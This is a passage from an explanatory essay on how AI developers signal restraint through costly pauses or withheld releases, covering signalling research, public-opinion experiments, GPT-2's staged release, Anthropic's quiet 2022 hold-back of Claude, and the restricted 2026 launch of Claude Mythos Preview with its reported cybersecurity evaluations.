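The sacrifice that makes a pause believable can also reveal how strong a lab's model is. A lab loses much more by holding back a model that would have led the market than by holding back a mediocre one, so rivals who see that a pause is a large sacrifice can infer that the model is valuable. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that revealing a lab's position in this way can make closely matched competitors take more risks. A lab could avoid part of this problem by accepting a penalty that does not depend on how good its model is, such as a fine for breaking a promise.

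### Four kinds of cost

Fearon described two kinds of costly signal. Quek distinguished four, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. In 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A sender ties its hands when it makes a commitment that carries a penalty only if broken. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. Such a commitment adds little burden for a company that already planned to run the tests, but a company that breaks it may have to answer to its customers, staff and regulators. Published threshold policies work the same way. A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival does, like the one in OpenAI's framework, reduces the penalty for backing out.

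The sender pays sunk costs up front, whatever it does next. For example, a developer or government that invests heavily in AI testing facilities has spent the money even if it later ignores the results.

Instalment costs are those the sender will bear in the future, whatever it does. CSET gives the examples of continuing verification of AI systems, and of tools that account for how data centres use their AI chips. The report also classes Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model in 2022 as an instalment cost.

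With reducible costs, the sender pays at the start but can recover some of the loss by keeping its word. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive, but they make a war less harmful to its own people, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. CSET's examples for AI include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. If a lab has promised to release only models that it can examine, paying for this research now makes the promise cheaper to keep.

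CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied-hands signals, but a sunk cost is the same whether or not the sender backs down. The six weeks a lab loses to a pause are evidence of what it was willing to give up, but losing them does not stop the lab from racing in the seventh week.

A pause also changes as a signal over time. When the lab announces it, all of the costs are promised instalments, and each week that passes turns another instalment into a sunk cost. Quek points out that instalments may need a further commitment behind them when the sender can stop paying. A lab can restart its training run at any time, so at first its rivals need some other reason to believe that it will finish the pause.

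### Do people find costly signals more credible?

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

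| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat significantly more credible than no cost did under every mechanism except instalments (p = 0.147). Quek suggests that people may discount future costs. If so, a lab's pause would be less credible on its first day, when the whole cost is still to come.

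A signal with a low cost was no more convincing than one with no cost, unless the sender could recover the cost. Fearon had suggested that this might be because a government that sends a half-hearted signal reveals that it was not determined enough to send a stronger one. If the same is true of AI companies, a token pause of a few days may not make a lab any more credible.

Comparisons along a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows. All four groups in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments, so the wording of the scenarios evidently mattered a good deal.

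The participants were also judging a threat to fight, whereas a developer that pauses is promising to hold back. They were bystanders with nothing at stake, but in an earlier experiment Quek had people play a signalling game for rewards. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts, but players who received the signal backed down as often as those who didn't. Roughly half of those who received a threat that cost nothing also backed down. Cheap talk may therefore work better, and costly signals less well, than the theory implies.

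### When an insincere actor will pay

In the example of the two labs, both gained equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case where an insincere actor gains more from being believed than a sincere one. In its scenario, the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries, and wants to convince its adversaries that it would not use it that way, so that they don't attack first.

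An aggressive American government would want to be believed even more than a restrained one, because it would be buying time to achieve dominance. It would therefore pay any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would pay, so its adversaries would learn nothing from the payment. The same could happen with companies. If the careless lab could take a permanent lead once its rival relaxed, being believed might be worth 20 to it instead of 10. It would then accept the cost of 14 and pause as well.

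Tied hands look better in principle because they penalize only a government that breaks its promise. But the penalty has to outweigh the gains from breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and a country with overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that a government places in escrow and loses if it breaks its commitment. Few governments have tried anything like this, and the assets might have to be enormous.

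Intentions can also change, although in most signalling models a sender's sincerity is fixed. Governments replace their officials, and people change their minds as they gain power. During a pause, a company can replace its chief executive, or its finances can get worse. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a partial remedy, because it lets a government renew its assurances as circumstances change.

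The conclusion is less pessimistic when adversaries are uncertain about what the technology can do and what the United States intends. A government then only has to make its adversaries confident enough in its restraint that they refrain from attacking. A paused lab may be in a similar position, since its rivals might slow down a little without being fully convinced.

Rivals would still need to know that the pause was real. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that to verify a promise to build only harmless systems, an adversary would have to confirm both that the known systems are harmless and that there are no unknown ones. For a pause in training, rivals would need to know that the lab has stopped the run it named and has not started another in secret. Checking that a company has not released a model is much easier.

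*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for. It also asks how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to misuse it. If the first companies to pause win praise and customers, others have a reason to describe ordinary delays as safety pauses, and rivals will learn to ignore such announcements.

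Foreign governments may not see a company's pause as the company's own decision. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that messages and actions can be a powerful signal when companies and governments combine them. Conversely, if a lab announces a pause while its government is promising to win the race, Beijing may see the lab as an exception or the pause as a ruse.

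### How the public responds to warnings

Most people cannot judge what a developer gives up by pausing, and many will see only a headline. Some critics of the AI industry have argued that headlines about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does, such as making biased decisions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom according to the Zurich research network DIZH, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

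People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and their concern about immediate risks stayed high even after they read the dramatic warnings. This suggests that a developer can warn about a catastrophic capability without making people forget about other problems. The experiments did not test whether people believe a company that issues such a warning about its own product, or whether they want the company to slow down afterwards.

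Some dangers may also move people more than others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and wanted messages that would mobilise people. A developer announcing a threshold has a different aim, and the announcement is usually about biological weapons or hacking, which are less remote than extinction but less familiar than losing a job.

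The evidence on whether the public would accept slower progress in return for safety is more direct. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. On average, participants from seven countries preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation, and they preferred international to national regulation. The effect for safety was in the same direction in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. Announcements that persuade people of the danger might therefore increase support for regulation, but the study did not test this, and other differences between people could explain the link.

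### Describing AI as a race with China

Support for caution might weaken when people hear that a foreign rival will benefit. The evidence from American polls is mixed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's account of a race for dominance. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These findings are compatible, since people can care about leading but care about safety more. The polls do not show how a particular message affects people's views.

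*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an experiment on this question. Some participants read a short article on the need to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking, who called for using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

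Only the article with Musk's warning had much effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views. Hawking's version also had little effect, even though it contained the same warning about war as Musk's. It is hard to say why the two warnings had such different effects, so the 27 percent figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

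The researchers also could not measure the effect of describing AI as a race, because every participant, including those in the control group, first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. They could measure only the effect of adding an argument about the race. Many participants also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29 percent also wanted more military investment.

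None of the experiments described here tested a real announcement that a model had crossed a threshold or that a developer had paused. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same announcement with and without a pause, and with and without a mention of China, then asking whether they believed it and what they wanted other companies to do.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race, like an actual race, carries risks because it may encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms pace or race can depend on what each expects of the other, so a widely repeated claim that a rival will never slow down could help start a race.

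Talk of a race also has a basis in fact. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) acknowledges that research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent and that China had announced ambitions for global leadership. A developer that never mentioned its competitors would leave out much of the reason it finds stopping alone so hard. It can describe that pressure without presenting victory as the goal.

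Companies have often gone further. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the largest technology firms promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the technology investor Marc Andreessen argued that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently support the 2018 argument.

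At least one president has given the race as his reason for dropping a safety measure. In 2026 Donald Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models 90 days before their release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The order he issued two weeks later shortened the period to 30 days. He may have had other reasons too, but the episode suggests a risk for any developer that mentions its lead when it announces a dangerous capability, because officials who oppose safety rules can quote the lead and ignore the danger.

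### False alarms

After most warnings about a model, the public will see no disaster. The model may never have been dangerous, or the safeguards may have worked, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. If people decide that developers are raising false alarms, they may ignore a later warning that matters.

Research on natural hazards gives this worry some support. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, cites evidence that repeated false alarms make warnings less credible and people less willing to act on them. The evidence for tornadoes is thinner. *Injuries and Post-Traumatic Stress following Historic Tornados*, a study of the Alabama outbreak of April 2011, calls research on the effects of warning messages scarce. It raises the possibility that frequent false alarms make people less likely to seek shelter, but does not test it.

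Experiments on collision warnings in cars have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers paid less attention to systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. One study even found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

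These findings are hard to apply directly to AI. A driver learns within seconds whether a warning was right, and a town learns within hours whether the tornado came, but if a developer warns that its model might help someone build a weapon, nobody may ever find out whether the warning was right. Tornado warnings also come with instructions, such as going to the basement, while threshold announcements usually include none for the public. The clearest danger may be that officials and other developers stop responding, and these studies did not examine people in their position.

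A developer that stays silent also takes a risk. The volcano study contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and at other volcanoes. Later assessments judged the evacuation justified although the feared eruption never came, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism. People may forgive a cautious mistake more easily than a missed disaster. They may be less forgiving of an AI company, though, because, unlike a volcano observatory, it sells what it warns about.

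According to the same study, people lose faith most quickly when they take a warning as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing, and being open about uncertainty can preserve trust. The phrase "cannot rule out" expresses that uncertainty, although headlines tend to drop the doubt. A developer could also report what it learned afterwards. If Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 4 had not needed its stronger safeguards and published the result, it would admit a false alarm but also give people a reason to believe that its next warning could prove right or wrong.

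## Two early decisions to hold a model back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude in 2022

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, looks in hindsight like a false alarm. The company held back the full model for nine months because it feared misuse, monitored for it, and released the model after finding very little. In 2022 Anthropic quietly held back its first Claude model and explained the decision only once it had begun to release the model. Neither company had capability thresholds at the time, so neither was following a published rule.

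### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

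OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. But it also published a technical paper with GPT-2's benchmark scores, and explained that the model was a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Rivals could see how far OpenAI had got and much of its method, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them could build their own version. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

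In May OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It had released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

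Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners studied how convincing GPT-2's text was. In one test by researchers at Cornell University, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. In a later Cornell study, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

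Other findings were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but the company thought a working filter would probably need to reach at least 99.9 percent.

This evidence showed that people could misuse GPT-2. To find out whether anyone was, OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was acting on it, and those people understood little about machine learning. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, attribute this discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, and report that it had declined by mid-May. If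 they are right, OpenAI's warning gave some people the idea of misusing the model. The paper also acknowledges that governments and skilled criminals do not plan in public forums, so the monitoring could not rule out misuse by the most capable groups.

By November, other organisations had released larger language models, so the final months of OpenAI's delay protected the public very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field what it called "a test case of a full staged release process".

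### Hype and closed doors

Many researchers thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. Packt Hub collected similar comments from Twitter. Machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding the model made it seem more powerful, and the company got to talk about saving the world.

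Riedl was in effect arguing that OpenAI sacrificed too little for its caution to be convincing. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to postpone, so it gave up little revenue, and its announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs. A careless company that wanted attention could have done the same. OpenAI may have been sincere, but outsiders had no good way to tell. Critics have made similar accusations about more recent warnings.

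The complaint that OpenAI had shut researchers out is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, since withholding an unremarkable model would have been a small loss to science. But OpenAI did restrict research on the model. It gave four research institutions access under agreements that allowed only approved uses and put no limit on the partner's liability. Partners had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds.

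Some researchers also thought that secrecy would weaken defences against fake text. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar model called Grover, argued that large text generators are the best tools for detecting what such models write. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because a detector built from a model that does not generate text consistently beat one built from a GPT-2 of the same capacity.

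OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment. It wasn't sure that withholding GPT-2 was right, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already did, and it wanted to start that discussion early. Some outsiders defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers have to consider how people might misuse the models they release. Six months after the announcement, MIT Technology Review reported that the field was still split over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

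Mistakes do little damage when a lab practises on a fairly harmless model, but people may remember the warning and forget that OpenAI called it an experiment. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay. He wrote that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of predicting when harms will come and how large and severe they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He called this a big problem when they use those forecasts to justify present policy. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

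### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained his own version of the full GPT-2 model. He had spent about 200 hours and up to €800 of his own money, and Google had given him free use of its computing power. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

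After talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI, Leahy decided not to release his model. OpenAI also helped him test it, and it was much weaker than he had thought. On one standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. Leahy's *Addendum* explains that he still kept the model private because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one and because releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

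In August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched GPT-2's scores on most of the datasets they tried. They had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that their success showed it was not. They also thought a public model would help people detect generated text.

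Anyone could therefore download a model of this size more than two months before OpenAI released its own. The students adapted their code from Grover, whose developers were still holding back its largest versions in May.

### Whether withholding GPT-2 slowed anyone down

Some developers did become more careful about what they released. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than the models already public. OpenAI had an interest in reporting that others had followed its example, but Leahy's change of mind is independent evidence that publicly holding a model back can influence people outside the company.

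There is much less evidence that anyone slowed down their research. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2 had.

Whether the announcement sped up research depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done. If it had released everything in February, as AI researchers usually did, rivals would have had the same scores and explanations, plus the model itself. Withholding the model probably did not accelerate progress compared with a full release. It did give people a reason to train their own copies, as the Brown students did, but a copy adds little to what the field can do. If OpenAI had instead said nothing, rivals would not have learned in February that a simple scale-up worked so well, so the announcement may have hastened their work.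 OpenAI could not tell how much. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement they were unsure whether or how soon other labs would build similar systems. They also found it hard to learn how far the replications had got, and recommended better channels of communication between labs.

Developers continued to use staged release after GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend it, but also describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. By April 2026 restricted access was common enough for TIME to publish an article that CSET lists as *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). OpenAI may have helped make the practice respectable, but later developers also had much more dangerous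 models and their own reasons for caution.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a public statement of its views on AI safety in March 2023, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it was careful about demonstrating what the newest models could do. It wrote that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

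OpenAI had narrowed that gap by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT and almost a year after training the first version. Anthropic may not have been holding Claude back for all of that year, since a newly trained model usually needs more work before customers can use it. In its statement, Anthropic did not say how much of the time it spent on that work and how much it chose to wait.

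Very few people outside Anthropic could have known about the decision in 2022, so it could not set an example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm will slow down if it can see a rival slowing down. A company that quietly holds back a finished model looks the same from outside as one that has nothing to release, or one that is racing in secret. If a competitor had heard a rumour that Anthropic had a working chatbot, but not that Anthropic meant to keep it private, it might even have sped up.

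But Anthropic had a good reason to stay quiet. It worried that showing people a capable chatbot would encourage others to build one, and announcing that it was withholding one would have had some of the same effect. OpenAI took that risk with GPT-2 when it published the model's scores and sample texts along with its reasons for caution. By staying quiet, Anthropic avoided the risk but gave up the chance to influence its rivals by example.

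By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and the chance to release the first widely used chatbot, which turned out to be ChatGPT. It also lost months of learning from customers' use of the model. The company has never had to show how large these losses were, and nobody can measure how popular Claude would have been in the summer of 2022.

It is also hard to know whether the decision slowed the race. If releasing Claude would have set off the same rush among competitors as ChatGPT did, Anthropic delayed that rush by months. But people might have paid little attention to a chatbot from a small, little-known company, and then holding it back would have had no effect on the race. The order of events also does not show that Anthropic's restraint led OpenAI to release ChatGPT, since OpenAI might have released it anyway.

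### The argument over CSET's comparison

In an October 2023 report, CSET used Claude as a case study in how companies can signal their intentions. It credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have prompted elsewhere, and with giving up revenue to promote better norms. CSET considered the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023 a less successful signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the card.

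Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a mass protest by employees. Axios (2023) cites media reports that the paper had been one source of tension between Altman and the board. Toner worked on it as a CSET researcher, and it was meant to help policymakers judge companies' intentions, not to tell OpenAI how to behave, but it could look like a director praising a competitor at her own company's expense.

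The comparison has a weakness apart from the question of loyalty. Anyone could read OpenAI's system card on the day it appeared, while Anthropic's delay became public only when it was ending. An undisclosed delay may be good evidence of a company's character once it comes to light, and may make the company's next promise more believable. But neither OpenAI nor anyone else could have learned from the delay in 2022 that Anthropic was holding back. Outsiders also had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of when the model was ready and why the company had waited.

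The silence also caused confusion later. Because Anthropic had never explained the terms of its restraint, some observers inferred from private conversations and a few published remarks that it had a general policy of never releasing a model more capable than its competitors' best. They were surprised in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised benchmark scores above those of its rivals. Anthropic had never published such a policy, but it had done little to correct the impression.

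## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a model judged too risky for general release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence. Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model four years earlier, but did so quietly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it had not released commercially.

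Anthropic paused only the release. In an online discussion started by joanv, a commenter points out that the company had made Mythos available internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the access programme of that name, Anthropic justified the restriction by arguing that defenders needed time to fix their software before other developers built similar models. It did not cite a capability threshold as the reason.

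### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos could both find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The company wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the computer.

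*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers found these flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Copies of the model each focused on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The researchers also note that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit, a qualification missing from *Project Glasswing*.

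The improvement in writing exploits was larger. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded in exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to join such pieces into complete attacks.

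Rivals learned a good deal about Anthropic's position from these numbers. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that they had not trained Mythos specifically for these skills, and that the skills had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A competitor could conclude that its own next model would probably acquire them too.

### What it withheld

Anthropic withheld the details of most of the vulnerabilities because more than 99 percent were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published cryptographic hashes of several of the withheld reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from it, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it produces the same fingerprint. Anthropic promised to publish each document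 within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

A hash shows that Anthropic had the document in April and has not changed it since, but specialists can judge whether the flaw is real or serious only when they read the document. The hash also puts a little pressure on the company to produce the document, because a failure to do so would be obvious.

The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws also rests largely on the model's own ratings. Professional security contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports. They gave the same severity rating as Mythos in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. That is good agreement, but the total depends on whether the remaining reports are as reliable.

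### Who could use it

The programme had eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

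The partners included Google but not OpenAI. Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, could therefore test the model directly rather than rely on what Anthropic published.

The announcement also served as a product launch. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised a "fundamentally new model class" to Amazon's cloud customers, although only approved organisations could use it.

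Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released two models of this class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 hands high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts these safeguards in some fields for trusted partners. In October Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

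### Independent tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos Preview before the model's deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI also tested Mythos on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, and it succeeded 73 percent of the time.

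AISI had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved later in its development. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos.

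Ten attempts is a small sample. By a standard statistical test, if two models were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes versus six about 37 percent of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is further evidence that the newer Mythos was stronger, and the research group Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from a wider set of tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well models write exploits. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview available to Glasswing partners was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI says that an early version of Mythos was nearly equal to GPT-5.5, and that several of the benchmarks people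 used to compare the two models were too easy to show the difference. It offers this as an explanation for why some sceptics had argued that the models were equally good.

### Did the announcement bring on a rival?

Anthropic's announcement is very unlikely to have spurred OpenAI to catch up, although GPT-5.5 had matched AISI's first Mythos result by May. OpenAI already had a new model nearly ready when Anthropic made its announcement. On 10 April the investor Brad Gerstner said on the *All-In* podcast that an OpenAI model code-named Spud would be out "any day now", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). Even if Spud was not the model that became GPT-5.5, training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI could hardly have planned and finished a new one in the few weeks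 between the Mythos announcement and AISI's May results.

Progress was also fast before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Another model like Mythos would have arrived fairly soon whatever Anthropic had said.

The announcement may still have affected OpenAI. A company can't train a model in a week, but it can bring forward a release, repackage an existing model or open an access programme. By 15 April OpenAI had GPT-5.4-Cyber, which *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) discussed alongside Mythos as a step up in capability. AISI had already included GPT-5.4 in its comparison with Mythos, so OpenAI didn't need a new frontier model to make the cyber version. OpenAI also began a security initiative called Daybreak, which Epoch AI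 counts with Glasswing as part of a surge of spending on finding flaws. Commentators treated both GPT-5.4-Cyber and Daybreak as counterparts to Anthropic's programme, but showing that they were responses to it would require knowing what OpenAI had planned before 7 April.

Any effect on research would take longer to appear. Competitors that read about the Firefox results might have given more computing power or staff to coding and security, but the benefit would show up in models released many months later and be hard to distinguish from progress they would have made anyway. AISI could not tell in May whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and even a faster trend would not show that the announcement had caused it.

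### Banks and software maintainers

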